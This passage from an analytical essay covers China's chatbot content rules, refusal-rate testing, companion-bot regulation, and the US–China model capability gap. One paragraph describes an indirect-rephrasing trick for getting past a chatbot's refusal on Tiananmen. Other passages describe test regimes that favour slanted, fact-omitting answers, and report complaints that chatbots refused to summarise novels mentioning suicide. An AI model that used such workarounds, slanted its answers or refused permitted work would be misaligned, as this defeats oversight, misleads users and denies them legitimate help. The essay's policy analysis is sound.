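The difference of ten answers matters because a model can have a high overall refusal rate and still fail completely on one subject. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. A model that answered all 20 questions about separatism and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96%, which would pass at 95% and fail at 97%.

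The result depends partly on which questions are sampled. With the minimum sample of 300 questions, a 95% threshold allows 15 answers and a 97% threshold allows nine. A model that would answer 30 of the 500 questions has a refusal rate of 94%. A random sample of 300 would contain 18 of those 30 on average, but about one sample in six would contain 15 or fewer, and the model would pass at the 95% threshold.

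The test also uses separate questions, whereas real users can rephrase a question or approach it indirectly. Bit Wise gives the invented example of a chatbot that refuses to tell a user about the Tiananmen protests. The user then asks for examples of false foreign reports about them, supposedly for research. A model could pass every test in the standard and still answer the second request. Bit Wise adds that tricks this simple do not work on commercial Chinese chatbots, partly because a refusal usually ends the conversation.

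The developer writes the questions and usually also runs the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require new questions for the second test, so a good score may be partly due to the model having learned those questions.

The gap in these tests that matters most to Knight's argument is that they don't measure slant. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and leaving out an important fact is not one of them. "False and harmful information" is on the list, but the company decides what counts as false. An answer that repeats the official position would probably pass.

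The third question bank may even encourage such answers. It must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The chatbot therefore has to answer nearly all of these questions while staying within political limits, and the easiest way to do both is to give slanted answers.

### The authorities' own tests

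To be registered, a company must pass its own tests and also create accounts through which provincial officials can test the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company tunes the model and submits it again, sometimes for several rounds. The officials do not publish their questions. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the main concern was the content of the answers. Some lawyers said that the Cyberspace Administration had given the testing to outside agencies.

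Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan for public chatbots, since the authorities can test a model and keep it offline. But the evidence is from 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing and differed from company to company.

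By August 2024, 190 models had completed registration. The government publishes no list of failures, and a company cannot technically fail because it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may have been repeating this process for a long time. Companies appear to stay in contact with regulators after launch, and the standard requires a new internal assessment after every important update.

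### Labels and humanlike chatbots

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and video. On 1 September 2025, China extended this duty with separate measures that require visible labels on AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a passage, but not what censorship removed from it.

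The newest rules concern emotional attachment. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies published interim measures on humanlike AI services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction". In *Are we human?*, Chen (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post that customer service, office assistants, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

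When someone has used a chatbot continuously for more than two hours, the provider must remind them to take care. Providers must also intervene when a user shows signs of dependency or extreme distress. They need users' consent to share conversations with third parties, unless the law requires them to share, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). For companion chatbots, the 2026 rules thus restore the protection of adults that the government dropped from the 2023 draft.

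Several companies withdrew products before the rules took effect. On 3 July ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, told users that it would shut down its custom agents on 15 July. These agents were characters with a fixed personality, such as a tutor or a companion. On 4 July Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) distinguishes these characters from the AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping.

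The timing strongly suggests that the rules caused the withdrawals, although Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". In Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, the state-run Global Times quoted an industry observer who thought weak commercial prospects had also contributed. The companies removed more than the rules appear to require, since a tutor with no emotional role would be exempt. They may have found it easier to drop the whole feature than to check what each user-made character was doing. ByteDance kept a separate companion app, and Doubao's notice directed users to it, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

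## Whether the rules held Chinese developers back

Filtering training data, writing test questions and waiting for official approval all take time and money. When China introduced its rules in 2023, several observers expected this burden to keep Chinese chatbots behind American ones. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Language models are unpredictable, so a developer can't guarantee that its chatbot will never write something forbidden.
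2. Chinese law holds the company responsible if it does.
3. Companies must therefore spend data, staff and time on preventing forbidden answers.
4. American companies do not have this burden.
5. Chinese models will therefore trail American ones.

Most people who worried about the rules made only part of this argument. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Washington Post that the rules would make it hard for smaller companies with no "compliance and censorship apparatus" to offer services. That could be true even if large firms such as Baidu did well. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, went much further. According to ChinaFile, he predicted that censorship made Chinese models as a whole unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". A Chinese AI developer suspected that Ernie Bot might be suspended soon after its release, because it was so hard to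 moderate a chatbot to the authorities' satisfaction.

Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances*, from July 2024, explained that developers train models more slowly if they have to search their data for sensitive material, and that the time and computing power they use for political guardrails can't go into making the model faster or more useful. Axios thought this could matter more to the race with the United States than American limits on chip exports.

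Knight is not known to have predicted that the rules would hold Chinese developers back. His argument about censored training text concerned the content of a chatbot's answers, and it would also apply to a Chinese model that outperformed every American one.

### The burden on companies

The Chinese authorities allowed for the unpredictability of language models. The national standard tolerates some unacceptable answers, and the government relaxed much of the draft before the Interim Measures took effect. Ernie Bot also survived the rules. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's AI industry after that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Kristy Loke, a contributor, writes that the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring good-faith innovation.

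The rules did burden Chinese developers, probably more than the written standards suggest. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe, at least ten times the official minimum. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, again at least ten times the minimum. About half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Two years later, Chinese developers still told Graylin they found the existing rules burdensome.

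None of these sources measures the burden in months of delay or as a share of a company's budget, but much of it looks like a fixed cost. A company needs roughly the same question bank for a small model as for a very large one, and it hand-checks a data sample of the same size however much text it collects. Fixed costs weigh most on small firms, as Toner expected, and much less on a company that can afford to train a leading model.

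The research exemption also limits the damage, because a laboratory can keep building and testing better models while it waits for approval. It loses revenue and user feedback during the wait. But foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' income, according to Graylin, and the Interim Measures do not cover services for them.

It is hard to say whether Toner was right about small firms. DeepSeek started in the summer of 2023, just as the rules arrived, and Moonshot is also a young company. But DeepSeek was hardly a typical start-up, because it was backed by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that manages around $8 billion. Graylin reports that the Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on display in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, but he attributes this to business pressures, including how little Chinese users pay for text chatbots. Firms that gave up before launching would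 not appear in such a count.

### DeepSeek and the spread of open weights

DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The company said it had achieved results comparable to those of American laboratories at a fraction of the cost. The following week, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon offered R1 on their cloud services.

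The research group Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each benchmark is assigned a difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which describes how sensitive scores are to differences in capability. A statistical procedure then finds the capability that best predicts all of a model's scores. R1 scored 139.3 on the index. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released two months before R1 scored 129.8. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 141.0 at its high setting, too close to R1 for the index to separate them reliably.

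Xu's prediction was therefore wrong, at least if he meant the ChatGPT that people were using in 2023. R1 was subject to the same content rules as Ernie Bot, so those rules don't prevent Chinese developers from building a competitive model. The rules may still have delayed R1 or made it perform worse, and its success alone doesn't show whether they did.

DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1, and other Chinese companies copied this approach. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), and engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) noted that Baidu had also begun to release the weights of some flagship models, almost a year before it opened ERNIE 5.5.

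Estimates of how many foreign companies use these models vary widely. ChinaFile quotes a partner at the American investment firm a16z as saying that 80% of the start-ups approaching it used a Chinese open model. It also cites an estimate that 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek, from Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers. Both figures could be roughly right, since a company that downloads a model's weights does not need a subscription.

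An open-weight release also helps a company that is short of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. Foreign users can also remove some political restrictions. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said was free of censorship and pro-Beijing bias.

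### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models still trail American ones, but the size of the gap depends on the index used to measure it. scaling01 estimated the gap for Kimi K3 by finding the American models that scored just below and just above it and counting the months since their release. On Epoch's index, those models were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put Kimi K3 about five months behind. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the gap was under two months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do particularly well, make up more than half of that index's weight.

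Chinese models have done less well on specialised tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. It and its American counterpart, CAISI, also assessed Kimi K3, as NIST announced in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored well below its US rivals.

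Other estimates use percentages. *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (Business Today, 2026) reported one from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Date | What the estimate compares | Chinese position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
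| March 2026 | Best model from each country | 2.7% behind | Business Today |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 months behind for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack ability | 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.2% on average for top US models | Shen |
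| October 2026 | Top models from each country | About 3% behind | China Daily |

The percentages are the least informative of these figures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, while Stanford put it at 2.7% in March, so the two organizations cannot be measuring the same thing. The estimates in months are easier to interpret. Most suggest a delay of four to six months in mid-2026, shorter than the earlier average.

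Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed. After Kimi K3's release, he wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 had outperformed every American model on the Artificial Analysis index except two very recent ones. But scaling01 points out that it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

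### Content rules or chips

The United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. China's Interim Measures followed in August 2023. Chinese chatbot developers have therefore worked under both restrictions for almost the whole period, so no one can tell from the size of the gap alone which one caused it.

The difference in computing power is large. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much computation to train as R1. But the two models had almost the same score, so more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Graylin reports that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading ones, and that Chinese laboratories still train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in other countries. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese hardware.

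Both Washington and Beijing limited the supply of chips. In August 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates chatbot content, pressed large Chinese technology firms to order fewer of Nvidia's H20 chips and buy domestic ones instead, according to ChinaTalk's chronology. The Trump administration had agreed the day before to let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

Events in November 2026 provide better evidence about chips. On 19 November, a US rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Z.AI had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person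 familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Interim Measures were three years old by then, so they are unlikely to have caused a new delay. However, these accounts come from anonymous sources, and a Chinese company has good reason to blame Washington rather than its own regulator.

Comparing Chinese models' performance across subjects could help isolate the effect of censorship. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago who studies free expression, told ChinaFile that political censorship also changes a model's training data on other subjects and so lowers its overall quality. If this effect were large, Chinese models should do worst on questions that depend on Chinese text and best in subjects such as mathematics. The evidence leans the other way. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China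 Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models could have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but were weaker at demanding reasoning. Kimi K3's result on FrontierMath fits his description, and censors have no reason to remove mathematics. But this comparison can only detect damage to the training data. It would miss the effect of moving engineers from research to compliance, which may make a company's models worse in every subject.

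It would be easier to measure that kind of delay if companies published the dates when they finished training each model, applied for registration and opened the service in China. The time between finishing training and opening the service would be an upper limit on the delay from content review. A chip shortage would mostly show up earlier, in how long training took and how large the model was.

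Developers in other countries are another rough comparison. France's Mistral faced neither Chinese content rules nor the American chip restrictions on China, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below R1's score from January. Developers can evidently fall behind for other reasons, such as having less money.

Distillation complicates all these comparisons. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. If this helped them catch up, the small gap could understate how much the content rules held them back. On present evidence, chips explain more of the remaining gap than censorship does, but nobody has measured how much either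 contributes.

### Restrictions at American companies

American developers also restrict their models, so this burden does not fall only on Chinese companies. ChinaFile reports complaints that OpenAI's chatbots would not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise novels that mention suicide. In the summer of 2025, the social network X suspended Grok after it accused the United States and Israel of committing genocide in Gaza. Most of these limits are company policy, although copyright law presumably explains the refusal to recite lyrics.

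Defenders of Chinese models often cite such cases, and Wang calls the comparison "the latest iteration of a well-worn false equivalence". She argues that American restrictions are usually meant to keep people safe and that the public can at least in principle debate them, whereas the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. Grok's suspension fits poorly with her point about intent, because the offending statement was political. Her point about accountability is stronger, because someone who dislikes one American company's policy can try another company's chatbot, while every public chatbot in mainland China has to follow the same political rules.

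Many users reply that they don't care. One person on a DeepSeek forum wrote that China's "internal matters are not mine", and others asked people to stop testing the model with political questions. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly use chatbots for questions such as "Where is my order?", so censorship rarely affects them. This helps explain why Chinese models spread despite their restrictions. But it doesn't refute Wang, because the two systems can differ greatly even if most customers never notice, and a user who asks only about code is unlikely to see a slanted answer about Taiwan.

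### Washington's control over releases

The American government took a much more direct role in 2026. A June executive order provided for a "voluntary framework" for developers to share their most advanced models with the government for review. Just Security notes that the order says it does not impose mandatory licensing and cites no law that would permit such licensing.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez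 Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the arrangement was licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* had described it as involuntary licensing in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Transformer also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of its models.

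These events weaken the contrast between state control in China and company policy in the United States. However, the American measures concerned security risks such as cyberattacks, while Chinese officials mainly examine the political content of answers. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that this difference might not last, because officials who decide whether a company may release its product can also demand concessions on speech.

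In one respect, American companies had less information than Chinese ones. Chinese developers can read the standard and its pass marks, although officials keep the test questions secret. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

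American controls may even have made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were. In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty. Estimates of the gap rely mainly on released models, so they would miss any stronger ones held back.
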